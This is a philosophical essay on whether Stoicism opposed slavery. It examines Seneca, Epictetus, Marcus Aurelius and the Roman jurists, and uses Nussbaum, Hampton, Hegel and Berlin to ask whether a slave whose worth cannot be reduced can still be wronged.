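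*The Perversion of Nature in the Slavery of Seneca's 47th Letter*, a conference abstract, argues that both the master and the slaves at these dinners live contrary to nature, which is a serious charge for a Stoic. The master has handed his bodily functions over to others, so that his caterers have to know what he is hungry for, while the slaves have to suppress even a sneeze. But the abstract also notes that Seneca thinks slavery is an inherent part of human life. He contrasts these dinners with an older Roman household in which masters and slaves were friends, and wants to return to it.

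In his letter, Seneca tells Lucilius to treat his inferiors as he would want his betters to treat him. Lucilius should talk with his slaves and invite some of them to dinner, choosing them by their character, since chance assigns people their duties. He should correct his slaves with words and use the whip only on animals.

Many of Seneca's reasons for treating slaves humanely are practical. He says that slaves who were allowed to talk to their masters used to be ready to die for them, while slaves who have to keep quiet in front of their masters talk about them behind their backs. He blames masters for turning their slaves into enemies. He also warns that a slave may become powerful. He had seen the former owner of Callistus, by then an influential freedman, refused entry at Callistus's door. Nancy Sherman, in *A Healthy Modern Stoicism*, concludes that expediency drives Seneca's humane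 advice more than social conscience does. That is fair to these passages but not to the whole letter. Seneca begins by insisting that slaves are human beings, and his advice to value them by their character does not appeal to the master's self-interest. He may have added the practical reasons because he expected most slave-owners to find them more persuasive.

At one point Seneca says that he does not want to get involved in too large a question, which in this translation is how Romans treat their slaves. In the Sententiae Antiquae translation, he likewise declines to "complain about the treatment of enslaved people". Robertson suggests that the remark may show Seneca saw a conflict between Stoic ethics and Roman society but did not want to challenge the whole institution of slavery. But Seneca is passing over further cruelties, and nothing in the sentence suggests that he had abolition in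 mind.

Later in the letter, Seneca imagines somebody accusing him of offering slaves the liberty-cap, the felt cap that Roman slaves wore when they were freed, and of pulling masters down from their position. He answers that he only wants slaves to respect their masters instead of fearing them, and that what is enough for a god is enough for a master. He knew that someone could read his argument as a case for freeing slaves, and he said that he did not mean it that way.

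### Whether a slave can do his master a favour

The third book of *On Benefits* discusses whether a slave can do his master a favour, a question that Hecato and others had raised. Some people divided helpful acts into three kinds. A benefit came from a stranger, who could have withheld it without blame. A duty came from a wife or child. A slave could give only service, because nothing he did gave him any claim on his master (3.18).

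Seneca argues that a slave can do his master a favour, because what matters is the giver's intention and virtue is open to everyone. If fear of punishment made this impossible, soldiers could not do their general a favour, nor subjects their king, because they obey under threat too. Seneca also says that slavery does not reach the whole person. A master buys and sells the body, but the mind is independent, and nobody can transfer it as property (3.20). Whatever a slave does beyond what his master can demand, he does freely, so it is a favour.

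Seneca's examples are mostly of slaves who saved their masters' lives. When the town of Grumentum fell, two slaves who had deserted to the besiegers ran ahead to their old house and drove their mistress out through the streets, saying they were going to punish her for her cruelty. They hid her until the killing stopped, and she freed them both. Under Tiberius, an informer at a dinner party saw a drunken guest called Paulus pick up a chamber pot while wearing a ring with the emperor's portrait, which was enough for a treason charge. Before the informer could produce his witnesses, Paulus's slave had moved the ring from his master's finger to his own (3.26).

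These stories show that slaves could be brave and quick-witted, and Seneca uses them to shame proud masters. But most of the stories are about loyalty to masters. Seneca's list has no case of a slave hiding a fellow slave from a cruel master, which would have been at least as brave.

Seneca also says in the passage that anyone who denies that slaves can do favours does not understand *ius humanum*, a phrase some English translators render as "human rights". In *Seneca on Human Rights in De Beneficiis 3*, Alex Long (2019) accepts "rights" as a translation but points out that the slave's right is to act virtuously. Nobody can give the slave virtue or prevent him from having it, so the right does not by itself oblige his master to do anything. The master becomes obliged only if he accepts a favour from the slave. He then owes the slave gratitude, and in two of Seneca's stories the slaves get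 their freedom.

Alex Long also notices a problem with how Seneca defines a benefit early in the work, as an act that gives joy to the person who receives it. A master who thinks it humiliating to owe a slave anything will feel no joy, so on that definition his arrogance can prevent the slave's act from being a benefit. Seneca never resolved this, which is an odd weakness in an argument meant to show that a slave's moral standing does not depend on his owner.

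### Musonius and Epictetus on masters

Musonius Rufus expected more of masters than Roman law required. According to Robertson, Musonius thought a slave may disobey an immoral order. He also objected to masters sleeping with their own slave women, which many people thought blameless because a master could use a slave as he liked. Musonius asked how such a master would feel if his wife slept with a male slave (lecture 12). The question was a good one to put to Roman husbands, but it relies on their jealousy and leaves out whether the slave woman had any choice.

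Epictetus's best-known remarks to a slave-owner come in a discourse about pleasing the gods at meals (1.13). A master is enraged because his slave has brought water that isn't hot enough. Epictetus tells him to be patient with the slave, whom he calls the master's own brother. He says that a man placed above others should not make himself a tyrant, and should remember who he is and whom he rules.

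When the master objects that he bought his slaves, Epictetus dismisses the law of purchase as the law of dead men. Robertson reads this as criticism of slavery as a legal institution. It does undermine the master's claim, because if the purchase counts for nothing with the gods, it is hard to see what entitles him to rule the slaves. But Epictetus does not say that the master should give them up. He tells the master to remember whom he rules, which assumes that he will go on ruling them. The discourse is about the master's temper, and Epictetus argues that having bought the slaves does not excuse losing it.

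The *Handbook* contains similar advice, with even less concern for the slave. If a student fears that his slave will turn out badly without punishment, Epictetus tells him that it is better for the slave to be bad than for the student to be unhappy. When the slave spills the oil or steals some wine, the master should tell himself that this is the price of a calm mind (section 12). A slave would have been glad if his master took this advice, but its purpose is to protect the master from anger.

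A far stronger statement circulates under Epictetus's name. The Internet Ancient History Sourcebook prints it among passages from his genuine work: "You avoid slavery, for instance; take care not to enslave." According to the passage, a free person could not bear to be served by slaves, just as a healthy person would not want to be served by the sick.

If Epictetus said this, he went further than any other Stoic whose words survive. But the saying does not appear in the four surviving books of the *Discourses* or in the *Handbook*. It comes from the maxims that later anthologies collected under his name, and those collections also contain sayings by other people. The standard modern editions leave it out of the fragments they accept as his. It could still go back to something in the lost books, since the idea that a slave-owner is himself a slave is very typical of him. Its meaning is also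 uncertain. The next line contrasts vice with virtue, so the "slaves" whom a free person cannot bear around him may be people with slavish characters. The fragment is too doubtful to count as evidence that Epictetus opposed slave-owning.

### What Stoics did as masters and rulers

Seneca owned slaves on several estates. In letter 12 he describes arriving at one of his country houses and asking who the decrepit old man at the door was. The man asked whether Seneca did not recognise him. He was Felicio, the bailiff's son (not Epaphroditus's cobbler of the same name). As a child he had been Seneca's pet slave, and Seneca used to bring him little figures as presents. Seneca joked about his missing teeth and went on to reflect on his own old age.

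In the year 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. Ancient custom required the execution of every slave who had been under the same roof, four hundred in all. Crowds gathered to protect them, and the Senate debated the custom but upheld it. Nero lined the road with soldiers so that the executions could go ahead. Tacitus's account in the *Annals* (14.42–45) does not mention Seneca, who was then still one of Nero's chief advisers. Seneca may have objected in private. In *On Benefits* he argues that masters can wrong slaves, and he cites as evidence an official who heard slaves' complaints of cruelty, lust and stinginess. According to Funk, that official was the city prefect.

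Marcus Aurelius had more power over slavery than any other Stoic, but he did not abolish it. He made it easier for slaves to become free, and later lawyers cited one of his rulings on the subject nearly twenty times. When plague had weakened the army, he recruited slaves as soldiers, and Robertson says that he freed them in return. He also ordered governors, magistrates and police to help owners find runaways, and let searchers enter the emperor's estates. Paul Barron Watson, a biographer whom Robertson quotes, explains this as part of a bargain in which slaves owed obedience to just masters.

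Robertson also cites P. Noyen (1955), who counted about sixty of Marcus's laws on slaves and freedmen and thought that he aimed at complete abolition. The law on runaways makes that hard to believe. Robertson himself argues more modestly that the economy depended on slaves and that an emperor who tried to free them all would have lost his throne. This is true, and it excuses Marcus for not abolishing slavery, but it does not explain why he made escape harder.

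In the *Meditations*, Marcus compares a man proud of catching Sarmatians, a people Marcus was fighting on the Danube, to a spider proud of catching a fly, and asks whether such men are not robbers (10.10). Robertson connects this with Dio's argument that capture is theft. But the passage is about pride in conquest, and Marcus never says that a buyer of captives has no right to them.

### The Roman jurists

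The jurist Florentinus gave one of the clearest ancient statements against natural slavery when he defined slavery as an institution of the law of nations by which one person comes under another's ownership "contrary to nature" (*Digest* 1.5.4). According to another maxim in the *Digest*, Justinian's collection of earlier legal writing, slaves count as nobody in civil law but not in natural law. Robertson quotes this maxim through the nineteenth-century French lawyer Firmin Laferrière.

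Laferrière credited the Stoics with these ideas, and some later historians also credit them with the empire's milder slave laws. Funk reports that historians disagree about the laws. Pringsheim and Wallon saw Stoic influence in them because so many officials and emperors had accepted Stoic ethics. Westermann thought the motive was practical, since war and piracy were supplying fewer new slaves and owners had to take better care of those they had. The surviving evidence does not show which explanation is right.

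It is also doubtful that the jurists' definition came from the Stoics. The idea is older than Stoicism. Alcidamas, a Greek orator of the fourth century BCE, said that nature made nobody a slave, and Aristotle wrote the *Politics* partly to answer people who held that slavery existed only by law and rested on force. The jurist Ulpian, who wrote the maxim that Laferrière quotes, said that natural law is what nature has taught all animals, but the Stoics thought that human beings and animals had no relations of justice (Diogenes Laertius 7.129).

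"Contrary to nature" also meant much less to Roman jurists than it would have to a Stoic. For Stoics, the aim of life was to live in agreement with nature, so an institution contrary to it ought to have been intolerable. The jurists meant that human beings had invented slavery, and they went on writing rules for buying slaves, inheriting them and torturing them for evidence.

### Did Stoicism oppose slavery?

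Robertson's case is strongest on Stoic principles. He can point to a sentence that calls mastery evil, to the belief that all people are kin, and to the Stoic denial that anyone is a slave by nature. John Sellars, whom he consulted, said one might expect Stoics with such a view of humanity to attack slavery as unjust. But no surviving Stoic text says that slave-owners should free their slaves because owning them is unjust, and no Stoic is known to have campaigned for abolition. Garnsey, as Funk reports him, is surprised that even Epictetus does not discuss whether slavery is just. Sherman says the Stoics never challenged the institution. Garnsey and Sherman describe Stoic teaching correctly, even if Robertson is right that its principles could have led to a condemnation of slavery.

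Funk offers several explanations for Epictetus's silence, among them that wealthy Romans depended on slaves and probably never thought of abolishing slavery, and that rich owners would not have paid scribes to copy a book that condemned them. Neither of these is very convincing. People did copy Dio's speech and Epictetus's attack on the laws of dead men, and the idea of living without slaves did exist. In *Every Good Man Is Free*, which also recommends servitude for fools, Philo praises the Essenes, a Jewish community, for keeping no slaves. He says that they condemned slave-owners for injustice and for impiety towards nature, who had borne and raised all human beings as brothers (79). The Essenes were not Stoics, but Philo puts their reasons in terms any Stoic would have recognised.

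Manning's *Stoicism and Slavery in the Roman Empire* gives a better explanation, which Funk summarises. The Stoics taught people to accept what providence had arranged, including the social order they were born into, and to behave well within it. They believed that a master who oppressed a slave harmed his own soul, so he had a reason to be kind. He had no similar reason to change the institution of slavery, because the Stoics believed it did not deprive the slave of anything good.

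The Stoics expected people to help others get preferred indifferents such as health, so a master had a reason to send for a doctor when his slaves were ill. If the Stoics had also counted legal freedom as a preferred indifferent, he would have had a standing reason to free them. No surviving Stoic text counts it as one, though it seems an obvious candidate.

Orlando Patterson attributes the Stoics' acceptance of slavery to their audience. In Funk's account of his work, Stoicism appealed to the Roman upper class because it gave a theoretical basis to attitudes they already held. They believed their success came from divine favour, and Stoicism taught that a divine reason ordered the world. This made it easy to think that Rome ought to rule other peoples and a master his household. Garnsey makes the related point that because the Stoics focused on inner slavery, neither they nor the ruling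 class had to justify owning slaves.

Patterson's view fits Roman Stoicism much better than it fits the early school. Zeno was a foreigner in Athens, his *Republic* gave no support to property owners, and his successor Cleanthes was poor. Much of what later Stoics said was awkward for masters too, as Seneca's imagined critic noticed. But Roman landowners could take up the philosophy without giving up anything they owned, and it required no more of them as masters than to control their tempers and treat their slaves decently.

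## Can a person whose worth is untouched be wronged?

If slavery takes nothing good from the slave, as the Stoics thought, a critic can argue that slaves have no grounds for complaint at all:

1. Something harms a person only if it takes away a good or brings an evil.
2. Virtue is the only good, and vice the only evil.
3. Slavery does not take away anyone's virtue or make anyone vicious.
4. So slavery harms nobody.
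5. People have grounds for complaint only if somebody has harmed them.
6. So slaves have nothing to complain of.

No surviving Stoic text contains the argument in this form, and the critic added the fifth step. Epictetus tells his students not to complain if they choose to go on living, but he means grumbling about one's lot. The complaint at issue here is an accusation against the master, which a slave could make calmly.

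### What counts as harm

The idea that nobody can harm a good person is older than the Stoics. Nussbaum, in *Compassion*, a chapter of *Upheavals of Thought*, traces it to Socrates' speech at his trial in Plato's *Apology*. Socrates seems to have thought that misfortune could still make a good life go somewhat less well. The Stoics denied even this.

Most people use the word "harm" more broadly than the Stoics did. *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation* (Gero, 2010) quotes the American philosopher Jean Hampton, who defines harm as any disruption of a person's well-being, including damage to body, state of mind, life plans or resources. By that definition slavery harmed nearly every slave in Rome. The claim that slavery harms nobody can therefore be true only in the Stoic sense. The Stoics used the word narrowly because they thought that nothing on Hampton's list makes a life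 better or worse, so their argument depends on whether virtue is the only good.

Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, suggests that the Stoics held that bad luck cannot lower a person's worth partly because they cared about equality. If it could, the well-born and healthy would be worth more than the poor and hungry. The Stoics also disliked picturing a virtuous person as a pathetic victim, moaning and begging for help. They preferred to say that she is complete, even if she has lost everything but her virtue.

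This is a good reason to think that shared worth is equal and that nobody can lose it, but it does not show that virtue is the only good. How much a person counts is a different question from how well her life is going. A doctor can regard two patients as equally important although one is much sicker. Nussbaum asks why the Stoics could not have followed Aristotle in separating virtue from happiness, so that a person might keep her dignity and still be badly off.

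She also argues, in *Compassion*, that the Stoic view undermines the admiration it is supposed to support. People admire someone who bears the loss of a child with dignity, but if the loss was not serious, it is hard to say what there was to bear. A Stoic could answer that we admire the person for judging correctly when nearly everyone else goes wrong. But that person's courage would then be rather like the skill of seeing through an optical illusion, and people who admire the bereaved usually admire them for more than that.

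### Whether slavery leaves virtue alone

By Stoic standards, hardly any slaves had virtue to lose, so the third step depends on whether slavery stops people from acquiring it.

Nussbaum distinguishes three things that the Stoics tended to treat as one. People are born with untrained capacities for reasoning and choosing. Care and teaching develop these into trained capacities. But a person also needs circumstances in which to use trained capacities, and someone who has learned to speak and argue well may live under a regime that forbids it. The Stoics thought the capacity for moral choice was complete in itself. Nussbaum replies that it is a preparation for something further, and that it needs love, food and education to develop. In *Compassion* she adds that deprivation that comes early enough or lasts long enough can affect a person's capacity for virtue itself.

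Nussbaum finds support in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Scialabba (2020), in *The Restless Cosmopolitan*, a review of her book *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, quotes Smith's description of a man who spends his whole life performing a few simple operations. Such a man has no occasion to use his understanding, so he loses the habit and in the end cannot form a just judgment even about many of the ordinary duties of private life. Smith was describing the free labouring poor of his own time, and he observed this effect without measuring it. But there is no reason to think that Roman slaves who did one task under guard for decades fared any better.

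The Stoics' idea of virtue is very close to good judgment about the ordinary duties of life. If Smith was even partly right, slavery keeps some people from virtue, and the argument fails by the Stoics' own standard.

A Stoic who admits that bad conditions can diminish people's ability to reason and act morally may seem forced to give up equality. Thompson (2019), in *The needs of strangers*, another review of Nussbaum's book, points out that this admission makes it harder to insist that all people have equal worth. She thinks every account of equality based on individuals' properties faces this difficulty, including Nussbaum's. She suggests instead an idea she finds in Cicero and the Stoics, that people are citizens of the world simply because they are human, as a child becomes a citizen of a country by being born there.

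Thompson admits that this has problems too, but it would suit Epictetus well, since he usually explains shared worth by descent from Zeus. Descent does not come in degrees, so Epictetus could agree that slavery stunts people's reason and still say that it does not lower their shared worth.

### Cruelty, poverty and Nussbaum's two tensions

Nussbaum's *The Worth of Human Dignity*, the third chapter of *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, is about two tensions in Stoic thought. One is between the Stoics' belief that dignity needs nothing from the world and their condemnation of cruelty. In her 2008 essay, Nussbaum says that the Stoic appeal to dignity leads either to quietism, accepting things as they are, or to inconsistency. She calls the Stoics quietist because they make no objection to slavery, on the grounds that the soul is always free within. She calls them inconsistent because they also say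 that respect for human dignity forbids a master to beat his slaves or use them for sex. She asks what is so bad about these acts if they affect only the body and the body does not matter morally.

In *Compassion* she adds that the Stoics drew an arbitrary line. If they objected to cruelty, they should have objected to slavery itself, and if they objected to torture, they should have objected to hunger. The phrase "no objection" to slavery is slightly too strong, since Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoic view that lordship over slaves is evil. But it is a fair description of Seneca, whose advice to masters she mainly has in mind.

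Nussbaum thinks Cicero turned this line of thought into a theory of duties that is still influential. According to Scialabba, she reads Cicero as holding that duties of justice, which forbid assault, rape, torture and the taking of property, are strict and bind everyone. On this reading, duties to give material help are weak and put family and close friends first, so a starving stranger can expect very little. Nussbaum believes people still think this way and do not feel they are torturing anyone when they refuse food to someone who needs it. She answers that some living conditions are an offense to humanity whether or not they change a person inwardly, and that they very probably will.

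The list of injustices includes taking property, which, like food, is an external. If a thief violates a rich man's dignity by taking his silver, a master seems to violate a slave's dignity by taking everything the slave earns, regardless of who owned those earnings under Roman law.

Scialabba doubts that philosophy is to blame. He suspects that strict duties cover what powerful people may need themselves, such as protection from one another. Only the powerless need food or schooling from strangers, so the duty to provide these stays weak. This seems a plausible explanation of why the rich neglect poverty, but not of why Seneca told masters to stop whipping slaves. Senators were unlikely to be whipped as slaves themselves, even if Seneca reminded them that their luck could change.

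The other tension is between equal concern for everyone and love for particular people. According to Literary Hub's *Is There Such a Thing as an Ethics of Cosmopolitanism?*, the Stoics could at best treat family ties as an efficient way to divide up a general duty to humanity. The extract favors Cicero's view that attachments to family, friends and country are valuable in themselves and help sustain a concern for justice.

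This tension matters for slavery because masters could break up families. Nussbaum cites Cicero's story of a Stoic father who, on learning that his child had died, replied that he had already known his child was mortal. A slave whose master had sold her son could expect similar advice. But Nussbaum points out in *Compassion* that a person can want equal concern for everybody without thinking that losses are unimportant. A Stoic could give up indifference to loss, agree that the mother's loss is terrible, and still believe that her son matters as much as a senator's.

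### What the Stoics could reply

One reply is that injustice lies in the person who commits it, so a master who beats a slave in a rage harms himself. In an essay arguing that nobody can injure a wise person, Seneca says that a poisoner is guilty even if the food makes the poison harmless. On this view, a master can do wrong without harming the slave in the Stoic sense.

The Stoics could condemn beatings and sexual abuse because these come from anger and lust, which are faults in the master. A man can own slaves, or ignore a beggar, without feeling either. Their distinction between cruelty and ownership was therefore not quite arbitrary, since it depended on the master's passions rather than the slave's injuries. This answers part of Nussbaum's charge of inconsistency.

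If slavery is wrong only because it damages the master's character, the wrong has very little to do with the slave. The slave can accuse his master of having a bad character, but his accusation counts for no more than a neighbour's. Suppose that two masters swing a stick at their slaves in the same rage, and one of them slips and misses. Both have behaved equally badly, so on this account the slave with the broken arm has been wronged no more than the one who wasn't hit. Or suppose that a master repents and becomes calm and kind. He has then repaired the only damage the Stoic recognises, and he owes the slave no apology, wages or freedom.

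A Stoic could also say that preferred indifferents such as food and safety give people real reasons to secure them for others. Nussbaum answers in *Compassion* that this theory has trouble justifying difficult or dangerous actions. Some Stoics risked their lives for political liberty, which suggests that they cared about it more than their theory allowed. She also quotes Kant's admiring description of the Stoic wise man, who wants a friend he can stand by in poverty, sickness or captivity, but who asks himself "What's it to me?" when he cannot save him. Marcus Aurelius is gentler. He compares a person who laments his bad luck to a child who has lost a toy, and thinks one should comfort the child while remembering that it was only a toy.

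According to Nussbaum, the early Stoics explained why anyone should bother with such things by saying that Zeus's providence made survival a natural concern. Modern admirers of Stoicism who do not believe in Zeus cannot use that explanation. Even if they could, a reason to provide something for a person does not give him a complaint against anybody. A Stoic master has a reason to cure his slave's fever, even though falling ill is not a wrong done to the slave. If slavery is only another condition that it would be kind to relieve, a master who refuses to free his slave is at worst ungenerous.

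The best Stoic reply is that such a person can still be wronged, because people owe justice to their fellow rational beings. Nussbaum doubts that there can be justice if externals have no value, because justice seems to be largely about who should get them. The Stoics can answer with Epictetus's comparison to ball players. The ball is worth nothing, but a player who trips another commits a foul, and the tripped player can rightly protest. Hecato seems to have reasoned similarly when he ruled that a wise man may not take a plank from a fool in a shipwreck, although the plank is only an external.

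The tripped player can protest because the other players owe him fair play. Gero uses the terms of the American jurist W. N. Hohfeld to define this kind of relation precisely. If Leopold has a duty to Stanley to pay him 50,000 francs, then Stanley has a claim against Leopold for the money. Some duties, such as charity, may have no matching claim, since a rich man can have a duty to give without owing money to any particular beggar. The duties Epictetus gives masters look more like charity, since a master owes them to God or to his own character. If the master owed decent treatment to the slave himself, the slave would have a claim and could complain when the master ignored it, whether or not he had lost anything the Stoics call good.

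### Denying a worth that nobody can remove

Nussbaum uses rape to show that a person can complain of an injury to her worth even though her worth has not gone down. Rape violates a woman's dignity, but it does not sully her worth, as people once thought it did. The rapist treats someone who can feel, reason and choose as a tool, and this is wrong because of the dignity she has before, during and after the rape. Nussbaum takes this example, and the example of unjust imprisonment, from Roger Williams, who defended religious liberty in seventeenth-century America. Williams called the conscience a precious jewel. He thought that nobody could take its worth away, but that a government could imprison it by banning worship or rape it by forcing people to convert.

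Hampton developed the same idea into a theory of wrongdoing. In Gero's account, she starts from Kant's view that all human beings have equal value and adds that people express things through actions as well as words. Her example is the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript. Because of its value, people ought to treat it in some ways and not in others, and anyone who knowingly burns it denies that value. Likewise, someone who knowingly ignores another person's entitlements denies the value on which they rest. He cannot lower the victim's value, but he can make it look lower. Hampton calls the result a moral injury and distinguishes it from harm.

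She illustrates this with a white farmer who burned and mutilated a black farmhand and his four sons. The men suffered appalling harm, and the farmer also encouraged everyone who knew about it, perhaps even the victims, to believe that black farmhands lacked the value of persons. Gero varies the case to separate harm from moral injury. If the farmer had only spat on the men in front of other farmers and farmhands, he would have done them little harm, but the moral injury would still have been serious.

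According to *The Hardened Heart*, an essay on forgiveness, people who are wronged feel hurt and resentful partly because of what the wrong implies about their worth. A Stoic would object that what other people think of a slave is an external, like reputation. If the master's opinion is false, the slave can ignore it, as he would ignore a man who told him that two and two make five.

The Stoic is right that the slave need not be upset. But a person has every right to object to a false accusation, even without believing it or being upset by it. In the same way, the slave's complaint is justified because the master's opinion of him is false. If the slave really were worth less than his master, as Aristotle thought of some people, the master would not be denying anything true. Hampton's theory therefore needs a worth that no master can reduce, which Epictetus attributes to every slave.

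A slave can stay calm without excusing his master. Hampton defined condonation as accepting, without protest, an act that deserves protest. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that people do this by giving up both the judgment that the act was wrong and the feelings that go with it. A Stoic slave who gave up his anger but kept the judgment would not meet that definition.

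Gero discusses a legal version of the puzzle. In Hohfeld's terms, a person has an immunity when somebody else lacks the power to change his legal position. The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives Americans an immunity against any law that would abolish their freedom to criticise the government. Such a law would have no force, so it is hard to say how passing it could wrong anyone. Gero's main example is Martin Luther King, who marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 without the parade permit that a city ordinance required. Gero assumes that the ordinance was unconstitutional and so could not oblige King to stay at home. He argues that the city still wronged King by acting as if it had the power to oblige him, because this denied the value that his immunity protects.

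On Epictetus's view of the will, any attempt to own a person likewise fails. The critic concludes that the attempt does not matter. Gero gives a good reason to think it does, because a person can wrong somebody by claiming a power over him that nobody could have.

### A slave whose master is kind

Flogging and rape are easy cases for Hampton because almost everyone can see the contempt in them. A harder case is a slave who works as secretary to a man persuaded by Seneca's letter on slaves. The master has never hit him, pays for his lessons, eats with him, and sincerely tells him that they are equals by nature and that only luck made one of them the owner.

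The comparison with the Book of Kells does not help here, because a book makes no choices and the secretary does. A library owns the book and keeps it at the right temperature without denying its value. If good care were all that the secretary's worth required, he would have nothing to complain of either. But Nussbaum, following Kant, says that anything with dignity is more than something for others to use for their own ends or trade on the market. The secretary has a market price. If his master goes bankrupt, creditors can sell him, and if his master dies, he will pass to the heir with the rest of the property.

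A further difficulty is that Gero thinks social rules largely determine what an action expresses. In most of the United States, beckoning someone with the palm up can be polite, but in China it is disrespectful. The meaning of owning a slave could vary in the same way. Roman jurists wrote that slavery was contrary to nature, and Seneca blamed it on chance. If everyone in the secretary's city believed this, they might see a slave as an unlucky equal. Owning the secretary would then not express that he was worth less.

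Gero's discussion suggests two ways to answer. One comes from Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who hold that an act can wrong a person by expressing the wrong attitude to her value, even if it does not damage that value. This covers a slave on a remote estate with no neighbours who might be misled about her worth. But it still requires the master to express a wrong attitude, and a kind master can cite everything he has said and done as evidence that he did not.

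The other answer starts from Hampton's claim that a person's value creates entitlements, and that someone who knowingly ignores them denies that value. If people are entitled not to be owned, the kind master ignores that entitlement every day. The secretary then has a complaint whatever his neighbours think, and the false message is a sign of the wrong rather than the whole of it. This seems the better answer, but it means that Hampton's account cannot show by itself that owning a person is wrong. That requires a separate argument that human worth creates this entitlement.

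Nussbaum can supply part of the reason. The secretary has trained capacities, but he can't make a contract in his own right, marry legally or move to another city. His master may let him live as though he could, but can withdraw that permission at any time. Seneca would say that the master owns only the body and that the mind remains independent. But a person who can decide anything in his mind and needs someone's permission to act on it has been denied much of the point of choosing. A Stoic who agreed would be admitting that the will has some claim to act in the world, but Epictetus said that only the impulse to walk is up to us, not the walking.

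### What the doctrine has to borrow

If only a loss of virtue can harm a person, and only harm can justify a complaint, then slaves have no justified complaint unless their reason has suffered. A Stoic can still condemn the master for the injustice in his character, but this does not give the slave anything to demand from him.

A Stoic can believe that no master can lower the worth a slave shares with other people, and still say that the slave is wronged, by dropping the assumption that complaints require harm. The slave's complaint is then that the master owed him the treatment due to a being with that worth and did not give it. This is compatible with the Stoic view that virtue is the only good. Epictetus and Cicero provide a basis for it, since both thought that masters have duties towards slaves. But the Stoics never said that slaves could claim decent treatment as their due, or that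 it included not being owned. Those two ideas have to come from the later tradition of rights.

Even this version cannot explain why some masters wrong their slaves more than others do. A kind master and one who rapes his slaves both deny the same worth, and on the strict Stoic view that all faults are equal, their wrongs would be equal. To say that the rapist does far worse, a Stoic would have to admit that the slave's body, her family and the years of her life matter in themselves, as Nussbaum says they do. Epictetus might have accepted that slaves have claims, but he would almost certainly have denied that such externals matter in themselves, because he thought a slave could be free only by ceasing to care about anything a master could take.

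## Does inner freedom teach resignation?

A slave who stopped caring about anything her master could take would be hard to threaten, but she might also have no reason left to resist him. Some of Epictetus's advice does sound like advice to put up with things. The *Handbook* compares life to a play (section 17). The playwright decides whether you play a poor man, a lame man or a ruler, and your job is to play the part well. Epictetus also says that the ideal Cynic must love the people who beat him (3.22). In the preface to *The Works of Epictetus* (1865), the American abolitionist Thomas Wentworth Higginson summed up Epictetus's teaching by saying that we should accept what we cannot control "not with resignation alone, but joyously", because an all-wise Father rules the whole.

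Whether the doctrine of inner freedom is true is a separate question from how it affects the people who believe it. Critics usually say that inner freedom is not real freedom, and they tend to assume that people who believe in it will submit. But someone could be wrong to call herself free in chains and still fight hard to get out of them.

### Hegel on freedom in thought

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel discusses Stoicism in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), just after a story about a lord and a bondsman. Two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as independent. One gives in because he is afraid to die, and becomes the other's bondsman. The lord has won recognition, but from somebody whose opinion he does not respect. The bondsman has to work on things for the lord, and he begins to see his own mind in the shape he gives them.

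For Hegel, Stoicism makes this discovery explicit. The Stoic decides that his thinking is what matters about him, and that he is free whenever he thinks. A lord who becomes a Stoic no longer depends on his bondsman to tell him who he is, and a bondsman who becomes one no longer looks for himself in his lord's will. Hegel writes that the Stoic aims to be free "on the throne as well as in fetters". Karatekeli (2018), in *Stoic Ethics and Its Evaluation by Hegel*, thinks Hegel most probably had Marcus Aurelius and Epictetus in mind.

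Hegel considers this an advance on the bondsman's position, but he has two complaints. First, the Stoic gets his freedom by turning away from the world, which stays as it was. A slave who realises that he is free in thought still has to get up when his master calls. Hegel calls this "merely the notion of freedom, not living freedom itself". He also complains that Stoic freedom is empty. The Stoics said that the good and the true were whatever is reasonable, and Hegel says such elevating words soon become wearisome.

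The charge of emptiness is unfair to Epictetus, who tells his students to work out their duties from their roles, such as son, brother or town councillor (2.10). Karatekeli similarly replies that the Stoics approved of marriage, believed that people have duties to all other human beings and, in Epictetus's case, ran a school, so they were hardly withdrawing from the world. Karatekeli also cites the philosopher Robert Solomon's suspicion that Hegel knew the Stoics mainly through Sextus Empiricus, an ancient critic who was not always fair to them. Karatekeli still thinks that Hegel is right about the side of late Stoicism that treats worldly affairs as nothing to us, and that the Stoics never reconciled it with their belief in social duties.

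Epictetus's ball players show how the two might fit together, since they play hard for something they do not value. But Hegel's point that pure thought has no content of its own and has to take it as given is better than Karatekeli notices. Epictetus takes that content from the roles people already have. A senator who asks what his role requires will learn that he should speak his mind in the Senate, but a slave who asks will get his answer from the society that enslaved him.

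Hegel insisted that freedom must be real, but James and Knappik show in *Hegel and Colonialism* (2025) that he defended the enslavement of Africans as a form of education. Unlike Epictetus, who never suggested that slavery was good for slaves, Hegel thought that forced agricultural work would teach enslaved Africans self-control and obedience to general rules, and that after some generations their descendants could live freely in a state.

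The French philosopher Michel Foucault took the opposite view of Stoic inwardness. According to Türkyılmaz's *On Foucault's Stoicism and Hegel's Critique of the Stoic Point of View*, Foucault thought that resistance to political power has to start from a person's relationship to himself, and he admired the Roman Stoics for working on that relationship. Türkyılmaz sides with Hegel and finds Stoic inner freedom too private. Foucault has a point about where resistance begins, because a slave has to stop believing that her master is entitled to obedience before she will defy him on principle. But losing that belief does not guarantee that she will defy him.

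### Berlin's inner citadel

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the best-known modern attack on this idea of freedom in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguishes negative liberty, which is not being prevented by others from choosing as one likes, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He thinks the Stoics wanted to be their own masters and achieved this by giving things up. A tyrant can threaten to take a man's property, imprison him, or exile or kill the people he loves, but has no hold on him if he no longer cares about any of these. Berlin calls this a retreat to an inner citadel.

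Isaiah Berlin compares seeking freedom by giving up desires to treating a wounded leg. You can heal the wound, or you can cut off the leg and train yourself to want nothing that requires one. He also calls this kind of freedom a sublime form of sour grapes, in which people teach themselves not to want what they cannot have.

The comparison with sour grapes is only partly right. The fox in the fable calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them. Epictetus was similarly dismissive of wealth and office, but he said so to the sons of senators, who could easily obtain them, and he would have said the same to a consul who already had them. A slave might take up Stoicism because nothing else was available to him, but that would not show that Stoicism was false.

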